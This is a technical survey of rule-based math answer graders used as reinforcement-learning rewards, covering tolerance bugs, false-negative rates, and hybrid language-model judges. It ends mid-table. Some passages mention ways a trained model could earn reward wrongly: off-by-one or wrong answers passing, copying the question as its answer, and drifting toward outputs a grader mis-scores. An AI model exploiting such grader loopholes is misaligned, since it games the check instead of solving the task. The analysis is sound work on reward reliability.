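With a relative tolerance of τ = 10⁻⁴, an answer of 10,001 passes against a reference of 10,000, because the difference of 1 is within the allowance of 10⁻⁴ × 10,001 = 1.0001. If the answer is 1,001 and the reference is 1,000, the allowance is only 0.1001 and the answer fails. In general, an answer that is one higher than the reference r passes when 1 ≤ 10⁻⁴(r + 1), which is true for any r of 9,999 or more.

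The grader accepts more wrong integers when the reference answer is larger. If the correct answer is 10!, or 3,628,800, it accepts every integer within 362 of it, so a solution that fails to exclude one arrangement still earns the full reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four grader configurations, found that a cascade with the same tolerance rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up.

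An absolute tolerance allows the same difference whatever the size of the numbers, which fixes the problem with large integers but causes other problems with small numbers and long decimals.

| Reference | Answer | Relative 10⁻⁴ | Absolute 10⁻⁴ | Exact match for integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 0 | 0.00001 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
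| 0.00002 | 0.00008 | rejects | accepts | does not apply |
| 123.45678 | 123.46 | accepts | rejects | does not apply |

The absolute tolerance accepts an answer four times too large in the fourth row and rejects a value correctly rounded to two decimal places in the last row.

Many libraries use both kinds of tolerance and accept an answer that meets either. The example in NVIDIA's guide sets both to 10⁻⁶, so an answer that is off by one passes once the correct answer reaches about a million. In dart-math, the relative tolerance is 10⁻⁹ and the absolute one is 10⁻⁸, so the same error passes only from about a billion. NVIDIA's guide recommends choosing tolerances based on the task's units and expected precision instead of using the same ones everywhere.

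For integers, the simplest solution is to allow no tolerance. The PRM800K grader rejects an answer if only one of the two strings is an integer, and otherwise requires a difference of zero. It therefore rejects 10/2 when the correct answer is 5, which matters little if the prompt asks for a single number.

The grader that Alibaba published with its Qwen2.5-Math models applies a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to all numbers, including integers. inclusionAI's training library AReaL includes a version of it. According to a comment in the code, relative tolerance has a large effect on results for GSM-Hard, a variant of GSM8K with much larger numbers. Some disabled lines below the comment would treat integers separately. They would first round the model's answer to the nearest integer, so 9,999.6 would pass for 10,000.

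### How the libraries differ

Many of these graders share code. The Qwen2.5-Math grader includes code from the original MATH release, the PRM800K grader and DeepSeek-Math, among others, and has itself been copied by later projects. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, for example, is a simplified version. Small changes between versions mean that related graders can return different results for the same pair of answers.

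The PRIME grader, whose rejections Xu and colleagues re-examined in *TinyV*, comes from the training project of the same name. It runs the PRM800K grader first and sends any answer that fails to a second comparison function, similar to the one in the Qwen grader. A copy of this second function is in *VLMEvalKit/math_utils/grader.py*. The PRM800K grader deliberately rejects 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000, and 12/36 when it is 1/3, but the second function accepts both.

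If either string contains π, the PRIME grader runs the second stage with both the full value of π and 3.14, so it accepts 78.5 as equal to 25π.

The DeepSeek-Math normaliser that Xin tested compares only strings. It drops a trailing unit but rejected all the unreduced fractions and rewritten sets in the audit. The other graders handle numbers, percentages and lists as follows:

| Grader | Two plain numbers | Percentages | Lists and sets |
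|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO scorer | identical text | keeps the percent sign | identical text |
| Qwen2.5-Math | relative tolerance 10⁻⁴ | allows a factor of 100 either way | position by position |
| PRIME | strict check, then relative tolerance 10⁻⁴ | allows a factor of 100 either way | position by position |
| dart-math | relative 10⁻⁹ or absolute 10⁻⁸ | allows a factor of 100, but not 1 for 100 | position by position, or as sets on request |
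| Math-Verify | rounding to a chosen number of places | turns 10% into 0.1 | as sets |

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* parses LaTeX answers into SymPy objects before comparing them. According to its documentation, it then tries comparing them as text, by structure, by numerical value and after simplification, with separate rules for sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities. The numerical comparison uses rounding, which CAMEL-AI's wrapper sets to six decimal places by default. At that setting, it accepts 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 but rejects 0.3333.

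**Lists, sets and intervals.** Commas separate both the thousands in a number and the items in a list. The DAPO, Qwen and PRIME graders all delete commas when the result is a number, so they parse the two roots "1,2" as 12, accept 12 as a correct answer and reject "2,1". The PRM800K grader, used alone, removes a comma only if three digits follow it, which is safer but still doesn't distinguish the number 1,234 from a list of 1 and 234.

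Brackets are just as ambiguous, since (1, 2) may be a point, an open interval or a pair of solutions. With set comparison turned on, dart-math accepts (2, 1) for (1, 2), which is correct for solutions but wrong for coordinates. The Qwen grader ignores the type of bracket when it compares lists item by item, so it accepts the closed interval [0, 1] for the open interval (0, 1). The function in *VLMEvalKit / math_utils /grader.py* also checks that the brackets match. Math-Verify treats intervals as sets of numbers, so it can also match {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} to {1, 2, 3, 4}.

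**Matrices.** The Qwen grader splits matrices into rows and cells and compares each cell with the usual tolerance. If that fails, it parses both matrices with SymPy and rounds the entries to three decimals, so it treats 0.0001 and 0.0004 as equal. Math-Verify also checks that the shapes agree. dart-math turns a column vector into a row and accepts a plain list in its place, which works for most exam answers but misses the error when a vector is wrongly transposed.

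The function in *VLMEvalKit / math_utils /grader.py* passes the model's text to Python's `eval` for some matrix answers, which executes any code the text contains. NVIDIA's guide warns against using `eval` on model output.

**Units.** Most of these graders delete units, because the question usually specifies one. As a result, the DAPO scorer accepts 5 km when the reference answer is 5 cm. Deleting units also makes a grader reject 1.5 hours when the reference is 90 minutes, because the remaining numbers differ. dart-math treats degrees more carefully. It drops the degree sign from 20° but converts the angle to radians in sin 20°.

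Percentages are harder because 50%, 0.5 and 50 can all be reasonable answers to the same question. The Qwen and PRIME graders accept an answer that matches the reference, the reference divided by 100, or the reference multiplied by 100. This handles missing percent signs, but the graders do it for every numerical question, so they also accept 0.5 and 5,000 when the reference is 50 apples.

Math-Verify depends on ANTLR, a tool that generates parsers, and reproducing a score requires knowing the versions of both Math-Verify and the ANTLR runtime. Math-Verify supports three versions of the runtime. Hugging Face recommends always specifying which one to install, and Xin notes that behaviour differs between them. Math-Verify itself has also changed often. *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (Kydlíček, 2025) lists fifteen releases between January 21 and February 27, 2025, followed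 by one in July and another in January 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the July release, 0.8.0, changed how the library handles boxed answers with units or percentages.

Math-Verify's settings matter as much as its version. It can repair malformed LaTeX such as `\frac13` during evaluation. Hugging Face recommends turning off this repair and the handling of equations when computing training rewards, so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX.

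### Bugs and unsettled specifications

Some of the behaviour above is plainly a bug, such as reading two roots as twelve or rejecting a correct fraction because a full stop follows it. In other cases the right verdict is unclear, because neither the problem nor the grader's documentation specifies which forms of the answer count. To separate the two, Xin lists what each grader claims to handle and counts a rejection as an error only if it falls within that list. The lists are partly a matter of judgement, and Xin published them so that others can dispute them.

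The PRM800K grader deliberately rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, because unreduced fractions shouldn't count as correct, according to a comment in cobi-inc's copy. But a paper on noisy rewards that Xin discusses uses the rejection of 12/36 as its motivating example of a grader's mistake. The rejection counts as a false negative only if the specification allows unreduced fractions.

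The PRM800K rule is also inconsistent because it applies only when both answers are fractions. An answer of 2/4 is marked wrong if the reference answer is 1/2 but correct if it is 0.5. If the reference answer is 12/36, the rule rejects 1/3.

Symbolic comparison has the opposite problem, since it ignores the form of an answer. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* lists $x^2-2x+1$ as a correct answer that string comparison wrongly rejected because the reference answer was $(x-1)^2$. Calling it correct is fair if the problem asked for the value of an expression, but if the problem was to factor $x^2-2x+1$, the model has only repeated the question. Similarly, a symbolic grader would accept $2^{10}$ as the answer to "compute $2^{10}$".

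Math-Verify blocks one version of this. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2, because a model could otherwise learn to copy out the inequality it was supposed to solve. If the reference is the inequality, it accepts the interval. The reference therefore has to be the first argument, and swapping the arguments changes the verdict on some answers without raising an error. Order also matters for chains of equations. If the reference is 101, a derivation ending in "= 101" passes, but if the derivation is the reference, 101 alone fails.

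Better algebra software can't resolve these cases, because the two strings don't contain the information needed. The dataset would have to store that information with each question, such as a required form, an answer type or a permitted numerical error. The OlympiadBench dataset supplies a permitted numerical error with its questions, and HKUST NLP's library uses it by default. For most other datasets, the developer has to pick a single convention for all questions, and it seems only fair to state that convention in the prompt.

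### Training only on answers that are easy to check

Developers can avoid most of these problems by choosing questions whose answers are integers, because string comparison is then nearly sufficient. DAPO-Math-17k contains problems that already had integer answers and others that a language model rewrote to have them. If the original answer was $\frac{3+\sqrt{5}}{2}$, the rewritten problem might give the form $\frac{a+\sqrt{b}}{c}$ for that answer and ask for a + b + c, which is 10.

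In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Math-Verify gave the Qwen3 models scores only 1.3 to 3.3 points higher than string comparison did on two years of AIME, a competition with integer answers from 0 to 999. On MATH-500, the differences were about 18 and 23 points.

The rewritten question must specify the simplest form, however, or a correct solution can fail. The number $\frac{6+\sqrt{20}}{4}$ equals $\frac{3+\sqrt{5}}{2}$, but its parts add up to 30 instead of 10. Different answers can also have the same sum, so a model that wrongly arrives at $\frac{4+\sqrt{3}}{3}$ will still answer 10 and earn the reward.

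The greater harm may be in what the model learns. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly plain numbers or simple expressions, and separately on 5,000 Big-Math questions that had produced false negatives. Both runs used the PRIME grader. They then tested the models on HardVerify-Math, 250 questions whose answers are hard to check by rule, and used language models to judge the responses.

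The model trained on easily checked answers scored 53.0%, and the one trained on Big-Math scored 58.6%, even though the grader had wrongly rejected many of its correct answers during training. When a small language model rechecked those rejections, the score rose to 68.7%. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 55.8%, 62.7% and 69.1%, respectively, in the same three setups.

Xu and colleagues conclude that training on clean, simple answers leaves a model underprepared for complex ones. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two training sets come from different sources and half of the test, HardVerify-Math, comes from one of them, Big-Math. The test questions don't overlap with the Big-Math training questions, but they probably resemble those more than DeepScaleR's. The gaps between the two PRIME runs, 5.6 and 6.8 points, are also small for a test of 250 questions.

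Training on easily checked answers did not consistently lower scores on ordinary benchmarks. The two runs of Qwen2.5-7B were within a point of each other on MATH and OlympiadBench. On AMC, another competition, the run trained on easily checked answers scored 6 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

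## How often rule-based math graders are wrong

Published false-negative rates for Math-Verify range from 5% to 61% of correct responses. The 5% comes from ordinary competition problems, and the 61% from problems that researchers picked largely because rule-based graders handle their answers badly. The rate also depends on the library's settings and on which model wrote the responses. False-positive rates on ordinary model output vary much less, and all the measured ones are below 2%.

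### Correct responses that graders reject

In the most useful test on ordinary training data, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets and collected 8,000 responses from four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference. As a check, two people labelled 1,000 responses, including 200 from a science set. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

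The comparison of the three graders uses only responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models. The table shows the percentage of correct responses that each grader rejected. The last column comes from WebInstruct-Verified, a training set that covers physics, finance and other subjects.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
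| verl string comparison | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The 86% average recall in the paper's introduction is for verl's string comparison alone. The other two graders can parse LaTeX and average 92% and 93% recall on the four math sets, so they reject about half as many correct responses. Precision on the math sets was at least 99%, except for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, where it was 98.8%.

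One of the rejected answers was $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$, where the reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$. A parser can match these only if it treats $C$ as a binomial coefficient and not a variable. Another rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4.

Math-Verify also rejected a larger share of correct responses from stronger models. Its recall averaged 92% on the two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to check. If they are right, a false-negative rate measured before a model is trained will probably underestimate the rate after training.

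These rates don't include errors caused by wrong reference answers, because GPT-4o was told to compare the answers without solving the problem. The labels also contain some errors, so a one-point difference between two graders means little.

Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based grader tested on MATH-500 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. Huang and colleagues found a somewhat lower false-negative rate on MATH, 5% to 8%. The gap may partly reflect what counts as correct. The abstract of Cai and colleagues' paper gives 12/36 against a reference of 1/3 as an example of a false negative, but some graders reject such answers on purpose.

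Finding zero false positives is weak evidence that a grader is accurate if the test contained few wrong responses. When a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If a model answers each MATH-500 problem once and gets 400 right, there are only 100 wrong responses to test, so a grader that rejects them all could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

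*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models combine the steps of a solution, applies the rule of three to its own strict symbolic grader. It found no false positives in 400 responses and gives an upper bound of 0.75%. However, some of those responses were correct, so the bound on the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses accepted, should be looser. The grader was also checked with a small language model that, by the paper's own account, gives credit for unfinished work, so it may accept the same wrong answers as the grader.

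### Problems picked because they are hard to check

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested graders on HardVerify-Math, the test set from *TinyV*. Half of its 250 problems are olympiad and MATH problems chosen because their answer formats tend to cause false negatives. Three models each answered every problem once, which gave 750 responses, about half of them correct.

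| Grader | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| verl string comparison | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify, called through verl | 31.6% | 0.0% |

The false-positive rates correspond to one, six and zero of about 364 wrong responses. The last two rows use the same library, so the 30-point gap between them probably comes from how the calling code sets up extraction and parsing.

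The 89.9% figure shows that string comparison can't handle these answers, but it doesn't measure how common they are in a training set. The science figures from Huang and colleagues seem more worrying because they come from WebInstruct-Verified, which people use for training. All three graders rejected at least 42% of the correct responses to its questions.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that Math-Verify agreed with the correct labels on only 10 of 168 test items (5.95%). Unless it accepted many wrong answers, nearly all of the 158 disagreements must be correct answers that it rejected. This test set can be used to check whether another grader does better on these cases, but not to estimate a general error rate.

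### Correct answers among the rejections

Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer Big-Math problems and found that 38.5% of the responses the PRIME grader rejected were correct. They counted a response as correct only if both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini accepted it.

The researchers read 200 of the responses labelled correct and found one mistake, an answer with a missing part. They did not do the same for the responses labelled wrong. Some of those were probably correct, because rejection by either model was enough for a response to be labelled wrong. The 38.5% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

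Grok-3-mini also sorted the affected problems by cause. The largest group had ordinary language in the answer or the reference. The second largest had formatting differences, such as missing spaces or different delimiters, and the third had notation differences, such as an interval in place of an inequality. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, over 50% of the rejected answers were correct.

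Data from Huang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how often the responses that Math-Verify rejected were correct. They include a baseline that guesses at random which of the rejected responses are correct, so its precision is, on average, the share that were correct. This precision was 24% for MATH, 7% for DeepScaleR, and 18% for each of the other two sets. Math-Verify rejected only 5% of the correct MATH responses, but these made up a larger share of its rejections than in the other sets because the model got few MATH problems wrong.

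When a model fails most of the time, a grader's overall error rate can be much lower than the share of correct answers it rejects. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* estimates that its grader rejected a correct answer, or used a defective reference, in 8.7% of all graded responses, which was 10.5% of the rejections. The grader therefore rejected about 83% of responses and accepted about 17%. If all the errors were rejected correct answers, the false-negative rate would be 8.7 out of 25.8 (the 17.1% accepted plus the 8.7% wrongly rejected), or about a third. The true rate is lower if some of the defective references didn't cause a correct answer to be rejected.

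Xu and colleagues also measured errors during training on their 5,000 hard problems, over 12 epochs with eight rollouts per problem. The same two language models labelled the rollouts afterwards, so their labels did not affect the rewards.

Early in training, the PRIME grader rejected every rollout for about 50% of the prompts, but according to the labels, only 35% of prompts had no correct rollout. So about three in ten of the prompts that looked unsolved had at least one correct rollout, and they contributed nothing to the update. The gap narrowed later in training.

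By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one false negative in the Qwen2.5-7B run, and 50.5% in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run. These counts are cumulative, so they could not fall. The model had answered each problem 96 times by the last epoch, so even a constant error rate would have produced a steady rise. The rise may still have come from the models trying more varied answer formats, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

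### Rewritten reference answers

All of these tests rely on labels from people or language models. Xin avoided labelling by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. A grader that rejects such a rewrite is wrong by definition, and a computer can generate as many rewrites as needed. The audit used 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately changed the meaning to test for false positives.

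Xin scores each of the four configurations only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the scores, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, aren't based on quite the same inputs. The last column below uses Xin's results for the remaining forms to compare all four on the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Configuration | Returned a verdict | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
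| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 100% | 95.2% | about 87% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | about 42% |

The string normaliser's lead disappears when sets and unreduced fractions count, since it rejects all of them.

The cascade accepted every rewrite for which it returned a verdict. It failed only when its parser crashed, which happened on every set and every unreduced fraction. In training, a crash would usually get a reward of 0, just as a rejection would, but an engineer would have to fix the parser instead of the comparison. The symbolic step seems to have contributed very little. The cascade and the string normaliser disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites for which both returned a verdict, and the parser crashed on unreduced fractions, where symbolic comparison should help.

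The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. That figure includes 8,313 rewrites in forms that the plain-expression configuration isn't meant to handle. Without them, the disagreement is about 36%, estimated from the rejection rates for each form.

Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the errors of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% for plain expressions. Xin concludes that most of the problem is easily fixed string handling rather than difficult LaTeX grammar. But about half of all the rewrites, 15,704 of 31,266, changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so whitespace and punctuation caused more errors than sets only because far more of the rewrites tested them.

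Xin acknowledges that models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often, so the audit is better for finding bugs than for estimating how often a grader will err in training. For example, when a model boxes its answer, the full stop usually comes after the closing brace, and extraction removes it. In the real responses that Xu and colleagues classified, formatting was only the second most common cause of grading errors.

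Xin invented 2,000 of the reference answers, because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in the source datasets. Without the invented answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin writes that the order of the four graders stays the same, but the cascade moves narrowly ahead of the string normaliser. The audit covers only open-source graders and includes no training runs.

The cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers in the audit, and the other three configurations accepted none. The 16.0% is the share of tested references that were 10,000 or above, so the same code would have accepted a higher share on a test set with larger numbers.

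### Accuracy by answer form

A second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), compared four graders with human labels on 5,556 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first grader required identical text, and the second normalised spacing and LaTeX commands before comparing the text. The third compared numbers with a tolerance, and the fourth, the flexible grader, could also handle percentages, fractions, and lists in any order. The table leaves out the third grader, whose results mostly match the flexible grader's.

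| Answer form | Responses | Identical text | Normalised text | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small number | 900 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 99.2% |
| Large number | 648 | 86.9% | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| Fraction | 900 | 72.0% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Square root | 680 | 89.0% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Interval or tuple | 728 | 63.5% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Other symbolic expression | 900 | 69.6% | 94.0% | 91.3% |
| Answer with a unit | 340 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 100% |
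| Trailing whitespace | 324 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.8% |
| Trailing full stop | 136 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |

Normalisation fixes most errors on fractions and intervals but makes no difference for units. The flexible grader handles units and small numbers almost perfectly but is the worst of the three on answers that end in a full stop.

The flexible grader had an overall accuracy of 97.4%, compared with 89.5% for the normalised text comparison, but it returned a verdict on only 36.4% of the responses, while the text comparison judged all of them. If used in training, the flexible grader would need a fallback for the other 63.6%.

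These percentages also exaggerate how much the graders differ in normal use. Xin sampled responses by answer form and by whether the rule-based graders agreed, to include enough rare forms and disagreements. Across all of the roughly 200,000 responses, the identical-text grader accepted 24.7% and the flexible grader 26.3%. The responses came from a small model that was mostly wrong, and wrong answers are easy to reject.

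Xin has doubts about the labels. Two annotators agreed on all 200 of the responses they both labelled, which Xin considers unusually good for a task with ambiguous cases. If two careful people disagreed on 2% of such responses, they would have less than a 2% chance of agreeing on all 200. Xin suggests that the annotators may have shared the same conventions for borderline answers or worked in sessions that were not separate enough, and recommends repeating the exercise with blinded annotators. The labelling is also described inconsistently, first as two people reviewing every response and then as both labelling only the 200.

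The labels are probably reliable when the answer is a small number, because there is little to dispute. For symbolic expressions, the gap of under three points between the normalised and flexible graders could easily depend on the annotators' conventions.

### Which figures can be compared

| Source | What was graded | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Strong model, four math training sets | Correct responses | 5% to 22% rejected |
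| Cai and colleagues | MATH-500 | Correct responses | 10.4% rejected |
| Huang and colleagues | Strong model, science and other subjects | Correct responses | 42% to 65% rejected |
| Tao and colleagues | Problems that are hard to check | Correct responses | 32% to 90% rejected |
| Huang and colleagues | Strong model, four math training sets | Responses not accepted by Math-Verify | 7% to 24% correct |
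| Xu and colleagues | Boxed answers to Big-Math | Responses rejected by PRIME | 38.5% correct |
| *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* | Multi-step problems | Rejected responses | 10.5% correct or graded against a defective reference |
| Xu and colleagues | Training on 5,000 hard problems | All rollouts | About 20% correct but rejected |
| Xin, rewrites | Rewritten reference answers | Rewrites in forms the grader claims to handle | 4.8% to 46.2% not accepted |
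| Xin, human labels | Small model, sample rich in disputed cases | Responses with a verdict | 75.9% to 98.2% graded correctly |

The first four rows share a denominator, so the differences between them reflect the problems, models and graders. The first two are the best guide for ordinary competition mathematics, where a grader that parses LaTeX probably rejects 5% to 15% of correct responses, and string comparison rejects more. The *TinyV* data imply a rate of about 10%, which is in the same range, although the 38.5% figure looks much worse.

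The three rows about rejections can't be ranked, because each share depends on how often the model was right. Xin's audit may reflect a confusion between these shares and false-negative rates. It cites Cai and colleagues for a false-negative rate near 38% on real model outputs, which is far from the 10.4% in Gupta and Joshi's survey but very close to the share of rejections in *TinyV*.

The two rows from Xin are useful for comparing graders within each study. Neither can be used to estimate an error rate for training, because one study uses artificial answers and the other deliberately over-represents difficult ones.

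The low false-positive rates need more caution than the false-negative rates. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses. Cases like the off-by-one answers were rare in those sets, but they could become more common during training because the model changes what it writes in response to the rewards.

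## Using a language model to check rejected answers

On ordinary competition problems, rule-based graders err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Many developers therefore keep the rules and have a second language model, the judge, recheck only the answers that the rules reject. A judge can recognise 45° and π/4 as the same angle without a rule written for that case, but it can also accept wrong answers.

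### Rules first, then a judge

In this hybrid design, an answer that passes the rule-based check earns a reward of 1 and isn't sent to the judge. If the answer fails the check, the judge compares it with the reference answer, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward.

Running the rules first keeps precision high because most rewards still come from them. It also stops the judge from rejecting easy correct answers, as small models often do. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used alone on DeepScaleR responses, rejected 23% of the correct ones, and they note that small models can overthink simple cases. When Math-Verify ran first, the two together rejected 3%.

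A hybrid grader also saves money, because the language model judges only the rejected answers. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to judge about 6,100 responses, or roughly 0.2 cents each. At that price, judging all 5.3 million answers from DeepSeek-R1's first training run would have cost about $11,000. A hybrid grader costs most early in training, when the model being trained fails most often.

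The judge checks only answers that the rules reject, so it can't correct false positives, such as 10,001 being accepted for 10,000 because of a loose tolerance. Some projects use the judge even less. *When2Think* (2026) combines Math-Verify with MARIO Eval, a grader that chooses an algebraic check based on the type of answer and can call a language model if that check is inconclusive.

### What the judge does to the error rates

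Huang and colleagues tested judges only on responses that Math-Verify had not accepted. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with no special training as a judge, recovered 59% of the correct answers among them (its recall), and 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong (an average precision of 0.79).

To see what this does to the combined error rates, let R be the judge's recall on the rejections and q the share of rejected wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

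$$\text{FN}_{\text{combined}} = \text{FN}_{\text{rules}} \times (1 - R)$$

$$\text{FP}_{\text{combined}} = \text{FP}_{\text{rules}} + (1 - \text{FP}_{\text{rules}}) \times q$$

In the earlier example, the grader rejects 60 of 600 correct responses and rewards 20 of 400 wrong ones. The judge therefore receives 440 rejected responses, of which 60 are correct. It recovers 59% of the 60, or about 35. These make up 79% of the responses it accepts, so it also accepts about 9 of the 380 wrong ones, which gives a q of 2.5%.

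| | Rules alone | Rules and judge |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 10% | 4.1% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 7.4% |
| Precision | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The false-negative rate falls by more than half, while precision drops by about one percentage point. A judge can improve the grader even if a fifth of the answers it accepts are incorrect, because it accepts so few.

The judge's precision would be lower than 0.79 on a weaker model's responses. If only 200 of 1,000 responses are correct, the same rules reject 20 correct and 760 wrong ones. A judge with the same R and q recovers about 12 of the correct ones and accepts 19 of the wrong ones, so its precision on the rejected responses is 0.39. For planning a training run, q is more useful than precision.

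The judge raises J only if R × FN(rules) is larger than q × (1 − FP(rules)). In the example, the first product is 0.059 and the second is 0.024, so J rises. If the rules rejected only 3% of correct answers, the same judge would lower J slightly. A judge is most useful where the rules reject many correct answers, and a developer with good rules and simple answers may not need one.

On MATH, Math-Verify rejected 4.9% of correct responses and the judge recovered 53% of those. The formula therefore predicts a combined false negative rate of 2.3%, which is what Huang and colleagues measured. Across their four math sets, Math-Verify and the judge together had a recall between 91.9% and 98.7% and a precision of at least 97.6%.

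### Gains in training

Huang and colleagues used the smaller 1.5B judge for their main training experiment. It had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50 on the DeepScaleR rejections. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO, once with Math-Verify alone and once with the hybrid. The average score on six math benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid run took 25.7% longer.

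More than a third of the 2.3-point gain comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 15.3 to 20.4. That exam has only 30 problems, although the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each. They also did one run per grader and reported its best checkpoint, so some of the difference may be luck.

The hybrid also raised scores with other training sets. With a different judge, the fine-tuned general-verifier, it raised the average from 58.7 to 60.6 after training on Skywork-OR1. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify rejects over half of the correct responses, it raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 41.4 to 45.0. The gain was largest where the rules were worst, as expected from the arithmetic, but the benchmarks differ too much for a firm comparison.

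Xu and colleagues' judge, TinyV, takes less compute. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones, to read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer and output "True" or "False". Some examples were real rejections by the PRIME grader, and others were answers that a larger model rewrote in equivalent forms. During reinforcement learning, TinyV rechecked the answers PRIME rejected, which added about 6% overhead.

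Average scores on four benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, the benchmark with answers that are hard to check. Without it, the averages rise by only 0.2 and 1.6 points, and the 1.6-point rise is mostly due to four more correct answers on AMC. PRIME also scored the other three benchmarks, so their scores would not reflect improvement on answers that PRIME can't parse.

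### Judges trained for the task

General-purpose models need a carefully written prompt to act as judges, and small models make many mistakes. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned models to compare answers.

Chen and colleagues trained 14 versions of xVerify, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on about 43,000 labelled examples. xVerify reads the question and the whole response, so it can find the final answer itself and then compare it with the reference answer. The training data included many rewritten answers, such as "Two thousand seven hundred" for 2700, and more than 1,000 variations of the sentence stating the answer.

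On the math questions in the xVerify paper's test set, Math-Verify graded 86.7% of answers correctly, the smallest xVerify model 94.6%, the 7B xVerify model 96.4% and GPT-4o 95.8%. Math-Verify trails by much more on the full test set, which includes multiple-choice and classification questions that it wasn't designed for.

For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) concentrated on disputed cases. They collected over a million responses from more than 50 models and discarded those on which three Qwen judges agreed. A stronger model then judged the rest with several prompts, and people labelled most of the cases still in dispute. CompassVerifier has a third verdict, "invalid", for truncated or repetitive responses, refusals and faulty questions. In a training log, this verdict would help separate a model's mistakes from those in the dataset.

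Their annotators also found more than 30 recurring kinds of judging error. One is accepting an equivalent but unsimplified formula when the question asks for a simplified one. A judge that sees the question can learn to avoid this error, but a hybrid grader may not send it such answers, because a symbolic comparison accepts them first.

### Better judges, similar training results

Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, used as a training reward, improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. In a similar result from Huang and colleagues, general-verifier did far better on the DeepScaleR rejections than the untrained 1.5B judge, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80. But the model trained with general-verifier scored 57.0, against 57.3 for the model trained with the weaker judge.

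One reason is that a better judge changes only the rewards the old grader got wrong, and the old grader makes few errors on simple answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* shows how much the effect of a better judge depends on the training data. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on DeepScaleR and on the Principia Collection, whose answers are all equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The first column below gives each grader's agreement with human labels on 168 difficult cases, and the others give average benchmark scores after training. The base model scored 13.3.

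| Grader | Agreement with people | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
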